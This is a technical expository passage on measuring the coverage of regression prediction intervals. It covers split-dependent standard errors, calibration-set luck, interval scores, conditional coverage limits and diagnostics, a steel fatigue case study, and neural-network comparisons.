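Many papers divide the standard deviation across their 20 splits by √20, as if the splits were independent, although they reuse the same rows. Kompa and colleagues report that linear regression had 94.5% coverage on the yacht dataset, with a standard error of 0.79 points over 20 splits. If each of the 308 rows had been an independent test case, used once, the standard error would have been 1.2 points. Reusing the rows can't provide more information than that, so 0.79 understates how much coverage might differ on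 new yachts. With 2,000 splits of the same rows, the same calculation would give a standard error of 0.08 points.

How the standard error is calculated can change whether a method appears to fall short of its claimed coverage. For red wines, linear regression had 94.25% coverage with a reported standard error of 0.23 points, so it was more than three standard errors below 95%. If each of the 1,599 wines were used once, the standard error would be about 0.55 points and the shortfall only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

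Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, observed that most significance tests in machine learning ignored the variation due to the choice of training set, and proposed two ways to account for it. A common correction for J random splits multiplies the variance between splits by 1/J + (test size)/(training size), instead of 1/J alone. For 20 splits with 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, this makes the standard error 1.8 times as large, or about 1.4 points for the yacht data. Repeating the splits still helps, because it reduces the influence of one lucky division of the data or one lucky set of starting weights.

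More splits don't supply more datasets either. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TabReliBench*, a benchmark of models for tabular data, use 81 regression datasets with five splits each, and treat the dataset as the unit of analysis. They sample at most 10,000 rows from each dataset and test on half of them. A large dataset thus has 5,000 test cases per split, which gives a standard error of 0.4 points at their main level of 90%. (Even so, coverage measures varied noticeably between splits, as a later section describes.)

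Averaging coverage over datasets can also hide errors in opposite directions, since 90% on one dataset and 100% on another average to 95%. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the absolute deviation from the nominal level, which is never negative, so sampling error inflates it. On test sets of 31 cases, a method whose true coverage is exactly 95% would have an average absolute deviation of about 3 points.

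### The luck of the calibration set

Coverage averaged over splits describes a procedure, but a user normally gets one fitted model, whose coverage may differ from that average. For split conformal prediction, statisticians can calculate how large the difference may be.

A bank that uses this method calibrates once and then applies the same d to every flat. With d fixed, the intervals have one true coverage, which is their share of hits over an unlimited supply of similar flats. A different calibration set would have given a different d, and so a different true coverage.

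To find the distribution, replace each calibration score by the share of all possible scores that lie below it. If the n calibration cases are independent and scores never tie, these shares are n independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The method sets d to the k-th smallest score, so its true coverage is the k-th smallest of the n uniform draws. This has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with mean k/(n + 1). When (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the standard deviation, which follows from the variance given by Angelopoulos and colleagues, is

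√(α(1 − α) / (n + 2))

At α = 0.1, which sets a target of 90% coverage, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration cases and about 1 point with 1,000. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes, since coverage will then typically lie between 88% and 92%. In *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, Marques (2023) calculates that 128 cases are needed to keep true coverage within five points of 90% with 95% probability, and 3,448 to keep it within one point.

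The conformal guarantee concerns only the mean of this Beta distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the lower tail determines how often a calibration set leads to serious undercoverage. With 100 calibration cases and a nominal level of 90%, k is 91. True coverage is then below 90% for about 45% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 6%.

Measured coverage is subject to both kinds of luck. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) stresses that finite samples matter twice: the calibration set fixes the true coverage, and the test set then adds error to its measurement. The number of hits has a beta-binomial distribution, which *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives for independent data and Marques for exchangeable data. Marques also notes that the hits are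 dependent even when the cases are independent, because all the intervals use the same d. For m test cases, the standard deviation of measured coverage is roughly

√(α(1 − α) · (1/n + 1/m))

With 100 calibration cases and 10,000 test cases, this is still 3 points, ten times what the binomial formula alone would give.

The two errors need different remedies. A larger test set might show the bank that its "90%" intervals have a true coverage of 86%, but it wouldn't improve them. For that, the bank needs more calibration data or a larger d. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) gives a rule for choosing d so that the one deployed predictor reaches the requested coverage with a stated probability. Suppose a user with 100 calibration cases wants to be 90% sure of at least 90% coverage. Under the Beta distribution, d must then be the 95th smallest score instead of the 91st. This raises average coverage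 to 94% but makes the intervals wider.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee of the same kind for models that replace slow engineering simulations. It addresses the problem that an engineer may need to know the error in one region of an aircraft, where a costly dataset contains few cases. With large calibration sets, the method gives the same result as standard conformal prediction.

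The known distribution can also be used to check the software. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends computing all the scores once, then shuffling them into new calibration and test sets at least 100 times and measuring coverage each time. This is quick because the model doesn't need refitting. If the average coverage differs from the nominal level by more than the theory predicts, the code probably has a mistake. The check cannot show whether the calibration set in use is a lucky one.

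### Judging coverage and width together

To compare interval widths across datasets with different units, researchers divide each width by a measure of the outcome's scale. Kompa and colleagues use the standard deviation of the training outcomes. In the Oslo data the standard deviation is 1.84 million kroner, so an interval 1.8 million kroner wide has a normalised width of about 1. For comparison, if outcomes are Gaussian, a 95% interval that ignores the features has a normalised width of 3.92.

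Romano and colleagues instead divided the interval width by the average size of the outcome. With a mean price of 4.28 million, the same Oslo interval would have a normalised width of 0.42. Normalised widths from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same divisor.

Widths are also hard to compare when coverage differs, and Zhao and colleagues compare them only at similar coverage. With Gaussian errors, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way and a 93% interval extends 1.81. A method with 93% coverage would have to widen its intervals by 8% to reach 95%. If its intervals are only 5% narrower than those of a competitor with 95% coverage, it has no advantage.

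Fuad and colleagues consider only methods whose confidence interval for coverage includes the nominal 80%, then rank them by coverage error, pinball loss, accuracy and width. A poor method qualifies more easily on a small dataset, because confidence intervals are wide when data are scarce.

The interval score combines coverage and width in a single number. It belongs to the family of proper scoring rules described by Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Under a proper rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For an interval from L to R and an outcome y, the score is

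(R − L) + (2/α) · (distance from y to the nearer endpoint, if y is outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. At the 95% level, 2/α is 40, so each krone by which a price falls outside its interval costs as much as 40 kroner of width. Suppose three methods produce intervals for 100 flats, with amounts in millions of kroner:

| Method | Average width | Misses | Average distance of a miss | Average interval score |
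|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.8 + 40 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 2.20 |
| B | 1.4 | 12 | 0.25 | 1.4 + 40 × 0.12 × 0.25 = 2.60 |
| C | 1.4 | 12 | 0.10 | 1.4 + 40 × 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.88 |

B has narrower intervals than A but a worse score, because its misses are frequent and large. C has the best score of the three even though its coverage is only 88%, because its misses are small. A good interval score therefore does not prove that coverage is correct.

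Because of the factor 2/α, the score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses for L and R. As in quantile regression, its expected value is therefore lowest when the endpoints are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. In the table, C could improve its score further by widening its intervals slightly.

Unlike coverage, the interval score depends on the size of a miss. A flat that sells for 10,000 kroner below its interval adds 0.4 million to the total, while one that sells for two million below adds 80 million. This suits a lender who fears large losses, but a few extreme sales can decide the ranking. Like log-likelihood, the score also improves when predictions are more accurate, so a method can score better without giving better uncertainty estimates. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025), a benchmark of calibration metrics for regression, found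 that the metrics often gave conflicting results. Researchers who report only one metric can therefore choose a flattering one, which is a good reason to publish coverage and width separately alongside any combined score.

### Heavy tails and formal tests

Some models return a standard deviation for each prediction instead of an interval. One can test these by dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation, squaring the results and checking that they average 1. One can also form intervals of ±1.96 standard deviations and count how many contain the true value. Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, compared the two tests on 33 datasets of material properties predicted by random forests.

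Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are more common than under a Gaussian distribution, affect the variance test much more than the coverage test. In a test set of 1,000 cases, one error of 20 standard deviations adds 0.4 to the variance test's average, which should be 1, but it counts as only one miss in the coverage test, changing coverage by 0.1 percentage points. Pernot judged 16 of the 33 datasets too heavy-tailed for a reliable variance test, but only 10 too heavy-tailed for the coverage test. Of the other 23, 18 passed the coverage test and five failed with slight overcoverage, never above 97%. The two tests agreed on 13 of the 17 datasets where both were usable.

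The coverage test works here at the 95% level. The scaled errors approximately followed Student's t distributions, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian, but unless the tails are very heavy, ±1.96 standard deviations still cover 95% of the distribution to within half a percentage point. This does not hold at one standard deviation, where coverage was above the 67% target in all 33 datasets. Pernot's advice therefore applies only to 95% intervals built from standard deviations. If a model returns interval endpoints directly, one can count how often the intervals contain the true value at any level, however heavy the tails.

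Pernot's test checks whether a Wilson interval for the measured coverage overlaps the range from 94.5% to 95.5%. LeDuc (2026) writes in *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets* that formal assessments of calibration rarely include this binomial uncertainty. LeDuc's test checks several nominal levels at once. A model's 50% interval lies inside its 75% interval, which lies inside its 95% interval, so each outcome falls inside the smallest, between two neighbouring ones, or outside them all. The test compares the number of outcomes in each zone with the number expected if coverage were correct. It uses a Bayes factor, a ratio that measures how much better the data fit miscalibration than calibration.

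LeDuc tried this on a simulated spring, with a predicting model that described its motion imperfectly. The test used six levels from 5% to 99% and counted a Bayes factor above 10 as a detection. When the model had a moderate error, the test detected it in 9% of trials with 20 cases, 64% with 200 and 98% with 2,000. When the model was correct, the test gave one false alarm in 1,000 trials with 20 cases and none with the larger samples. The result depends on a prior, and LeDuc warns that the choice of prior matters most when there are few cases.

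Very large test sets create the opposite problem, because a formal test will reject a method whose true coverage is 94.9% instead of 95%, a difference hardly any user would care about. LeDuc therefore also tests whether coverage lies within a tolerance band, which in the example extends 2.2 points either side of 95% and 5 points either side of 50%. A user who worries only about intervals that are too narrow can make the test one-sided.

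## What can a correct average conceal?

High coverage in one group can offset low coverage in another. If coverage is 98.75% for 80% of flats and 80% for the rest, for instance, the average is exactly 95%. A group making up 5% of the flats could even have no coverage at all, if every other flat's interval contained its price. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's 95% ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as higher coverage among older patients made up for it.

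The first section described a useless procedure that returns the set of all numbers with probability 95% and an empty set otherwise. Checking coverage by group would not expose it, because its coverage is 95% in every group. Its infinite average width would expose it, but a milder version can have an acceptable average width.

### Gaming coverage and width

*Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two doctors who estimate recovery times. In past data, 60% of patients recovered within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years", which gives 60% coverage. Bob tells a random three-quarters of patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 years". His coverage is also 60% (0.75 × 80%), but his average width is 3.75 years (0.75 × 5), which is shorter than Alice's 4 years and so scores better. Yet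 he tells a quarter of his patients that they will recover at once, whatever their condition, and a patient who asks twice may get two different answers.

The same manipulation works with any conformal method. For a claimed level of 1 − α, the method returns a single point with probability 1 − p and an interval of level (1 − α)/p otherwise. Whether this lowers the average width depends on how fast width grows with the level. With Gaussian noise, it raises the average width at 95%. For p = 0.98, the remaining intervals need a level of 96.9% and are 4.32 standard deviations wide, so the average width is 4.24, compared with 3.92 for ordinary 95% intervals.

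The trick reduces the average width when raising the level widens the intervals only slightly. Min and colleagues simulated noise that falls into two separate clumps, so an interval has to span both at either level. At a nominal 80% with p = 0.96, the trick reduced the average width from 21.9 to 21.3, while coverage stayed at about 80%. They add that the conditions for the trick to work are common when the model is misspecified.

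The trick assigns points and intervals at random, so it preserves any conditional coverage that the original method had. Min and colleagues therefore propose a separate check, interval stability, which measures how much the interval changes over repeated runs of the method on the same case. They don't expect anyone to use the trick on purpose, but they worry about methods with random components, such as a network that learns the size of the errors. A researcher who retrains that network several times and reports the run with the narrowest intervals gets a similar spurious gain. The interval score offers some protection, because no random mixture of intervals can have a better expected score than the interval between the true quantiles.

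### What one test set cannot separate

The differences between test outcomes and predictions combine noise and model error. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the model error has a standard deviation of 0.5, for a total of √1.25 ≈ 1.12. A method that swaps the two, estimating 0.5 for the noise and 1 for the model error, gets the same total. Its prediction intervals are correct, but its confidence intervals for f(x) are twice as wide as they should be.

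Sluijterman and colleagues concede that this may not matter to someone who only needs prediction intervals for one dataset, but it matters to a physicist who wants to know the function behind noisy measurements, and to anyone who uses model uncertainty to detect unfamiliar cases.

Even a test set that included the true values f(x) would not settle the question, because a network's errors at different x come from the same uncertain weights and so tend to occur together. In the extreme case, the first section's line through the origin, y = ax, even a perfect confidence procedure has coverage of either 0 or 100%. Sluijterman and colleagues give two reasons why the published coverage of prediction intervals is nevertheless often close to nominal. The errors of a flexible model are less closely linked than those of a line, and noise may be much larger than model uncertainty. If noise dominates,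 coverage can look right however bad the estimate of model uncertainty is.

Their alternative is to simulate the data and measure coverage separately at each point:

1. Choose a true function f(x) and a noise level σ(x), and fix the features of the training and test cases.
2. Generate new outcomes, train the model and build the intervals. Repeat this 100 times.
3. For each test case, average the probability that its interval contains a new outcome over the 100 runs. With Gaussian noise, this probability is Φ((R − f(x))/σ(x)) − Φ((L − f(x))/σ(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
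4. Average the squared difference between these coverages and 1 − α over the test cases.

They call the result a Brier score, although it compares a coverage rate with its target instead of a forecast with an outcome. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = (average coverage − (1 − α))² + variance of coverage between cases

An ordinary coverage test measures only the first part.

Sluijterman and colleagues used this to compare Monte Carlo dropout with a bootstrap, which trains 50 networks on resampled data and adds a constant noise variance. The true function was (2x − 1)³, with x between −0.5 and 0.5. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 + x², so it was 3.5 times as large at the ends as in the middle. At a nominal 90%, the bootstrap had better average coverage than dropout, 86% against 83%, but a worse Brier score, 0.011 against 0.005. By the formula above, the standard deviation of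 coverage across values of x was almost ten percentage points for the bootstrap and at most four for dropout.

Dropout's intervals were too narrow by a similar amount almost everywhere, so simply widening them would largely correct the problem. No single adjustment can correct the bootstrap's intervals, because they were too wide at some points and too narrow at others.

Dropout did not come out ahead in every test. In another simulation, few training cases had x near zero. Dropout's coverage was 83%, slightly closer to the nominal 80% than the bootstrap's 87%, but its confidence intervals were narrowest where data were scarce and wider where data were plentiful. Model uncertainty should be greater where data are scarce, and the bootstrap's intervals did widen near zero.

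This test requires simulated data, because the true function and noise must be known. Sluijterman and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-picked function "may not be representative of real-world situations", so they also built a simulation from the Boston house prices. They fitted a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to the real prices and used it as the true function. They then fitted a second forest to the squared errors and used it as the true noise variance. At a nominal 80%, both methods had average coverage close to the target, but their Brier scores were 0.034 and 0.029, which means that coverage for a typical house was 17 or 18 points off. Those figures depend on the choice of a forest as the true function, which a method that itself uses trees would fit more easily than real house prices. The simulation also assumes Gaussian noise.

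### Why no method can guarantee conditional coverage

Real data usually contain only one sale for each exact combination of features x, so nobody can count hits at a single x. Split conformal prediction comes with a proof of marginal coverage, but Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, showed that no useful proof of this kind exists for conditional coverage, which is coverage at each x. In Barber and colleagues' version, if a method has conditional coverage of 1 − α for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected width at almost every x. The exceptions are values of x with a positive probability of recurring exactly, such as a blood type.

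A finite dataset cannot rule out unusual prices among flats with particular features. Suppose a method guarantees 95% coverage for every set of features in any market, and learns from 1,000 sales. Around one flat's features, we can choose a region so small that only one sale in a million falls inside it. Suppose a second market is identical to the first except that every flat in this region sells for a billion kroner. With a probability of 99.9%, none of the training sales comes from the region, so the data look the same in both markets and the method returns the same interval for the flat. The guarantee applies to the second market too, so this interval must contain a billion kroner almost 95% of the time. The same argument works for any other sum, and an interval this likely to contain any given number has infinite expected width.

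A weaker promise might seem within reach: 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. One can achieve it by brute force, with intervals that have marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 that is 99.5%. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of cases, fell in one group containing 10% of cases, that group would still have 95% coverage. The main theorem of Barber and colleagues says that no method can do essentially better. For continuous features,

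expected width ≥ the minimum over c from 0 to 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · W(1 − cαδ)

where W is the smallest average width that intervals with the given marginal coverage could have if one knew the distribution. Setting c = 1 gives the brute-force solution, and c = 0 gives the procedure that returns everything or nothing. With Gaussian noise of constant size, the minimum is at c = 1, and the intervals have to be 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. For groups as small as 1% of cases, they have to be 78% wider.

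The proof relies on the promise holding for every group. If no two flats have identical features, some list of features picks out exactly the flats in a sample that sold for extreme prices. That list defines a group, so the intervals must contain even those extreme prices 95% of the time.

Coverage can be guaranteed within groups if the user names the groups in advance. Mondrian conformal prediction runs the split conformal procedure separately in each group, with its own d. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues compute a d for each group and use the largest one that applies to the case. The intervals have reasonable widths as long as the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of calibration data. A bank can therefore guarantee 95% coverage in each of ten city districts, but the guarantee doesn't extend to groups chosen later. *Conditional predictive inference with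 Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) surveys other relaxed targets that researchers have pursued since.

The theorem limits what a method can guarantee without assumptions, not what it can achieve on a particular dataset. If the distribution changes smoothly with x, some methods approach conditional coverage as the amount of data grows, but whether a given method has come close has to be measured.

### Coverage within groups

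The simplest method is to divide the test cases into groups and count how many intervals in each group contain the true value. Smaller groups give less certain estimates. At 95% coverage, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points for a test set of 1,000 cases, but 2.2 points for each of ten groups of 100.

The choice of groups matters more. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, warn against grouping by outcome. Suppose outcomes are Gaussian and the 95% intervals are exactly right. A group made up of the most extreme outcomes then has zero coverage, because those are the outcomes that the intervals are supposed to miss. A bank that sorts flats by actual sale price will likewise find too many misses among the most expensive ones, even with perfect intervals. It should sort them by predicted price instead. (Coverage for each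 class, the counterpart in classification, comes up in a later section.)

Another option is to group cases by the width of their intervals. This can't reveal the typical fault of basic split conformal prediction, which gives every interval the same width, so all cases fall into one group.

Researchers who don't know where to look can search for the worst group. *Knowing what you know* (2020) introduced worst-slab coverage, which searches bands of the feature space. A direction v gives every case a single number, v · x, for instance 0.8 times the floor area plus 0.6 times the storey, after rescaling. A slab is the set of cases for which this number lies between two limits a and b. The procedure tries many random directions and all possible limits, keeps only slabs that contain at least a share δ of the test cases, and reports the lowest coverage it finds:

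worst-slab coverage = the minimum over v, a and b of the share of hits among cases with a ≤ v · x ≤ b

Searching for the worst slab tends to underestimate its coverage. Suppose 20 groups of 100 cases each have a true coverage of 95%. By chance, the worst of the 20 will have a measured coverage of about 90.6% on average. A slab search compares far more groups. Braun and colleagues confirmed the bias by simulating hits that were independent of the features. As they added features, the measured worst-slab coverage fell further below its true value, because there were more directions to search and so more chances to find a slab with low coverage by chance.

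A worst-slab result is therefore misleading without a reference point. One remedy is to find the worst slab in one half of the test data and measure its coverage in the other half. Another is to shuffle the hits and misses among the test cases and repeat the search, which shows how low the worst slab's coverage falls by chance alone. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) learns its groups from validation inputs only, so the test results cannot influence the choice of groups.

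### Predicting the misses

If coverage is the same for every case, nobody can predict from the features which intervals will miss. Braun and colleagues test this by labeling each test case as a hit or a miss and training a classifier to predict the label from the features. They then check whether the classifier does better on unseen cases than always predicting the target coverage, 1 − α. They call the improvement the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT.

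In their recommended version, the classifier only predicts whether a case's coverage is above or below the target. With a 90% target, a case predicted to be above scores +0.1 for a hit and −0.9 for a miss, and the signs are reversed for a case predicted to be below. With a perfect classifier, the average score equals the average absolute difference between conditional coverage and the target. In the example that opened this section, that would be 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 percentage points.

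A weaker classifier has a lower expected score, so ERT tends to understate how uneven the coverage is. A clearly positive score is evidence of uneven coverage, but a score near zero may only mean that the classifier missed the pattern.

Braun and colleagues compared the diagnostics on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected the noise. They built one set of 90% intervals with split conformal prediction, which gave every case the same width, and another from the true quantiles, which had perfect conditional coverage. With 1,500 test cases, the results were:

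| Diagnostic | Constant-width intervals | Perfect intervals | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% | 90% |
| Coverage in the worst cluster of similar cases | 86.8% | 88.1% | 90% |
| Average gap across clusters (points) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| ERT (points) | 9.1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Worst-slab coverage flagged both sets of intervals, and the clusters flagged neither. ERT distinguished the two sets, and its estimate of 9.1 points was close to the true average deviation of 9.8. The simulation suits a classifier, which can find the one relevant feature, while clustering uses all eight equally. But grouping also predicted misses poorly on eight real datasets. It recovered on average 34% of the largest ERT found by any method, compared with 69% for LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees.

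Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, also train a classifier on hits and misses, but use it to estimate each case's probability of coverage. Their index is the average absolute difference between these estimates and the target, and they divide it into an undercoverage part and an overcoverage part. When average coverage is exactly right, the true values of the two parts must be equal. In the opening example, each is 3 points. They also report the share of cases with too little coverage and the average shortfall among those cases, which are more informative when the average is right. In the example, these are 20% and 15 points.

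Their index treats the classifier's estimates as correct, so errors in the estimates can make even coverage look uneven. ERT is less prone to this because it scores the predictions against unseen hits and misses. Zhou and colleagues also caution that learning the coverage of an arbitrary method can be as hard as learning the full distribution of outcomes for given features. They expect the task to be easier for relatively stable methods.

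### A worked case: the fatigue strength of steel

Steel parts can crack under repeated loads far below the stress that would break them at once. Measuring a steel's resistance to this cracking, called its fatigue strength, takes long tests, so engineers would like to predict it from the steel's composition and heat treatment. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (Boruah, 2026) compared seven kinds of 90% prediction interval on 437 steels, with fatigue strengths from 225 to 1,190 megapascals (MPa), over 50 random splits of the data.

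Two methods failed on average coverage alone. Intervals from the spread of 100 resampled models, which leave out the noise, had 65% coverage, and raw quantile regression had 76.5%. The other five were all within about three points of 90%. Boruah then divided the test steels into quarters by predicted strength, with limits taken from the training data:

| Method | Average coverage | Average width (MPa) | Coverage, weakest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Strongest quarter | Width, strongest quarter (MPa) |
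|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 91.8% | 97.9 | 97.9% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 75.8% | 97.9 |
| Normalised conformal | 90.6% | 95.0 | 90.7% | 94.0% | 90.1% | 87.2% | 169.5 |
| Mondrian conformal | 93.0% | 106.5 | 92.8% | 93.9% | 91.7% | 93.5% | 200.5 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 92.0% | 200.3 | 90.8% | 98.8% | 97.1% | 81.6% | 341.9 |
| Gaussian process | 88.7% | 72.8 | 97.4% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 73.9% | 89.1 |

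Split conformal and normalised conformal prediction have almost the same average coverage and width, but their coverage differs by more than 11 points for the strongest quarter of steels, where Boruah notes that design margins are tightest. The Gaussian process has the narrowest intervals, and a user might accept its average coverage of 88.7% as close enough, but its coverage in that quarter is the worst of the five methods.

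The model's predictions for the strongest quarter of steels were not biased, but their errors had a standard deviation of 40.9 MPa, about 2.7 times that for the other steels. Split conformal intervals extend 49 MPa above and below the prediction for every steel. If the errors for the strongest quarter were Gaussian, these intervals would contain 77% of the outcomes, close to the measured 75.8%.

Normalised conformal prediction divides each error by a predicted error size. Boruah trained the model of error sizes on errors from steels that the strength model had not seen, which avoids relying on its misleadingly small training errors. The method made intervals narrower for most steels and much wider for the strongest, so the average width hardly changed. However, Braun and colleagues found that more even coverage often requires larger prediction sets.

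*Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2023) links the success of such methods to implicit assumptions about the data. For normalised intervals, the scaled errors need to have the same distribution throughout, since a single d applies to all of them. In Boruah's data, the raw quantiles used by conformalised quantile regression were off by different amounts in different quarters, so the method's single correction widened intervals that didn't need it and was still too small for the strongest steels.

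The strongest quarter contains about 109 different steels, and reusing them across splits doesn't add more. If each steel counted once, the standard error at 90% coverage would be 2.9 points. Split conformal prediction's 14-point shortfall is almost five times that, but normalised conformal prediction's 2.8-point shortfall is about one standard error and may be due to chance.

Boruah attributes the Mondrian method's overcoverage to its small calibration groups of about 22 steels. With exactly 22, the rule uses the 21st smallest error, which Boruah treats as a level of 95.4%, or 21/22. Expected coverage is 21/23, or 91.3%, by the rank argument, so rounding at that group size does not fully explain the measured coverage of 93%.

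The Mondrian guarantee also applies only to Boruah's four quarters, and the strongest steels within the top quarter may still have lower coverage. The roughly 87 calibration steels could be divided into nine groups at most, because at the 90% level each group needs at least nine calibration cases for a finite interval. With nine groups, the width of each group's intervals would depend on its single largest error.

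## Which methods reached nominal coverage in the neural-network comparisons?

In 2021 and 2022, three groups of researchers measured how often neural networks' prediction intervals contained the outcome, using some of the same datasets. All three drew the test cases at random from the same source as the training cases, so there was no distribution shift. Their results for ensembles still differed widely. On data from one power plant, ensemble intervals had 40% coverage in one study, 94% in another and 98% in the third. Much of the difference comes from how each study handled noise.

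### Seven methods at the 95% level

Kompa and colleagues tested seven methods on nine UCI datasets, with 20 splits of each. Two of the seven were cheaper variants, last-layer SVI and last-layer dropout, in which only the final layer of the network is random. Averaged over the nine datasets, their figures are:

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest | Highest | Average gap from 95% (points) | Average width |
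|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 96.0% | 88.6% (energy) | 99.9% (naval) | 2.5 | 1.86 |
| SVI | 95.9% | 90.6% (wine) | 98.1% (yacht) | 2.0 | 1.55 |
| Last-layer SVI | 95.6% | 86.5% (wine) | 99.4% (naval) | 3.0 | 1.29 |
| Linear regression | 94.3% | 89.6% (energy) | 96.5% (power plant) | 1.3 | 2.23 |
| Ensemble | 62.7% | 39.2% (wine) | 91.6% (yacht) | 32.3 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 60.2% | 35.7% (wine) | 92.1% (naval) | 34.8 | 0.81 |
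| Last-layer dropout | 17.9% | 9.3% (concrete) | 26.8% (naval) | 77.1 | 0.19 |

Widths are in standard deviations of the training outcomes, and the gap is the average absolute deviation from 95%.

Three methods had average coverage above 95%, and Kompa and colleagues consider linear regression's coverage to be within sampling error of 95%. They highlight last-layer SVI because it had the narrowest intervals of the methods that reached 95%.

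Last-layer SVI's average coverage makes it look better calibrated than it was, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Its coverage was only 86.5% for red wines, about ten standard errors below nominal, but more than 99% on the energy and naval datasets. Of the top four methods, it had the largest average gap from nominal coverage, and linear regression, the only one with average coverage below 95%, had the smallest.

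Undercoverage also explains some of why last-layer SVI's intervals were narrower than linear regression's. On the wine dataset, last-layer SVI had 86.5% coverage with intervals 2.36 standard deviations wide, compared with 3.16 for linear regression. If the errors were Gaussian, reaching 95% coverage would require intervals 31% wider, or about 3.10, which removes most of the difference. On other datasets, undercoverage doesn't explain the narrower intervals. On the yacht dataset, last-layer SVI had 99.0% coverage with a width of 0.69, while linear regression had 94.5% coverage with a width of 2.36.

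### Were the ensembles overconfident?

Kompa and colleagues attribute the poor coverage of ensembles and dropout to "overly confident and tight prediction intervals". The intervals were certainly too narrow. "Overly confident" suggests that the spread of the predictions was a poor measure of model uncertainty, but the lack of a noise term could also explain the narrow intervals. Kompa and colleagues apparently used only the spread of the predictions to build them. This is an inference from their description, but it can be checked against their results.

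On the power plant data, the Gaussian process had 96.1% coverage with intervals 0.98 wide, while the ensemble's intervals were only 0.25 wide. If both methods had Gaussian errors of the same size, the ensemble's coverage should have been about 40%, and it was 40.1%. The ensemble's predictions were therefore probably about as accurate as those of the Gaussian process, but its intervals were about a quarter of the necessary width.

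If missing noise is the cause, ensembles should also do best where the features almost determine the outcome. Last-layer SVI gave its narrowest intervals on the naval, yacht and energy datasets, which suggests that their outcomes are the most predictable. Ensembles had 80%, 92% and 87% coverage on these three, and at most 67% on the other six. Coverage was only 40% on the power plant dataset, although the plant's output is also fairly predictable. That dataset has 9,568 rows and just four features, so the networks probably agreed closely on the average output, which would make their spread very small without reducing the noise.

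On the yacht data, dropout intervals were wider than the ensemble's (0.54 against 0.45) but had only 39% coverage, compared with 92%. Missing noise does not fully explain this gap. Either dropout's predictions were less accurate, or its intervals were too narrow where its errors were large.

The small number of networks (40) matters too, though less. The usual software default puts the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of 40 predictions close to the second smallest and second largest. Even if the outcome behaved like the prediction of a 41st network, it would fall between those two only about 90% of the time (37/41).

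Kompa and colleagues say they evaluated the methods as people typically use them. Their result is a reason to be cautious about treating the spread of an ensemble as a prediction interval.

### Dropout with and without noise

Dewolf and colleagues tested this more directly by running dropout both ways on the same ten datasets. One version based the interval only on the variance of 50 dropout runs. In the other, the network also predicted a noise variance for each case, and the interval used the sum of the two variances. They set the nominal level at 90% and averaged the results over 50 random splits, each with 20% of the data held out for testing.

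Including the noise term raised average coverage from 62% to 94%, while accuracy stayed about the same on most datasets. For example, both versions explained 94.5% of the variance in the power plant's output, but adding the noise raised coverage from 35% to 94%. It also made the intervals four times as wide.

The 35% also agrees with the earlier study, in which Kompa and colleagues measured 43% coverage for dropout at a nominal 95% on the same power plant data. Under Gaussian errors, 35% coverage at a nominal 90% corresponds to about 41% at a nominal 95%.

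Dropout was one of several methods in the comparison, which covered four families: Bayesian methods, ensembles, direct estimation of the interval, and conformal prediction. The neural networks had a single hidden layer of 64 units. Dewolf and colleagues tested each method as it was, and again after a conformal step that used half the training data for calibration. The table gives the average over the datasets, with the lowest and highest results in brackets:

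| Method | Coverage without calibration | Coverage with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, no noise term | 61.7% (30.9–96.2%) | 90.2% (89.7–91.3%) |
| Dropout with predicted noise | 94.1% (86.5–100%) | 90.3% (90.0–90.9%) |
| Deep ensemble with predicted noise | 94.1% (88.4–99.5%) | 90.1% (89.3–90.9%) |
| Quantile regression | 90.0% (80.7–99.7%) | 90.1% (89.9–90.4%) |
| Gaussian process (eight datasets) | 88.3% (78.2–92.8%) | 89.6% (85.9–90.2%) |
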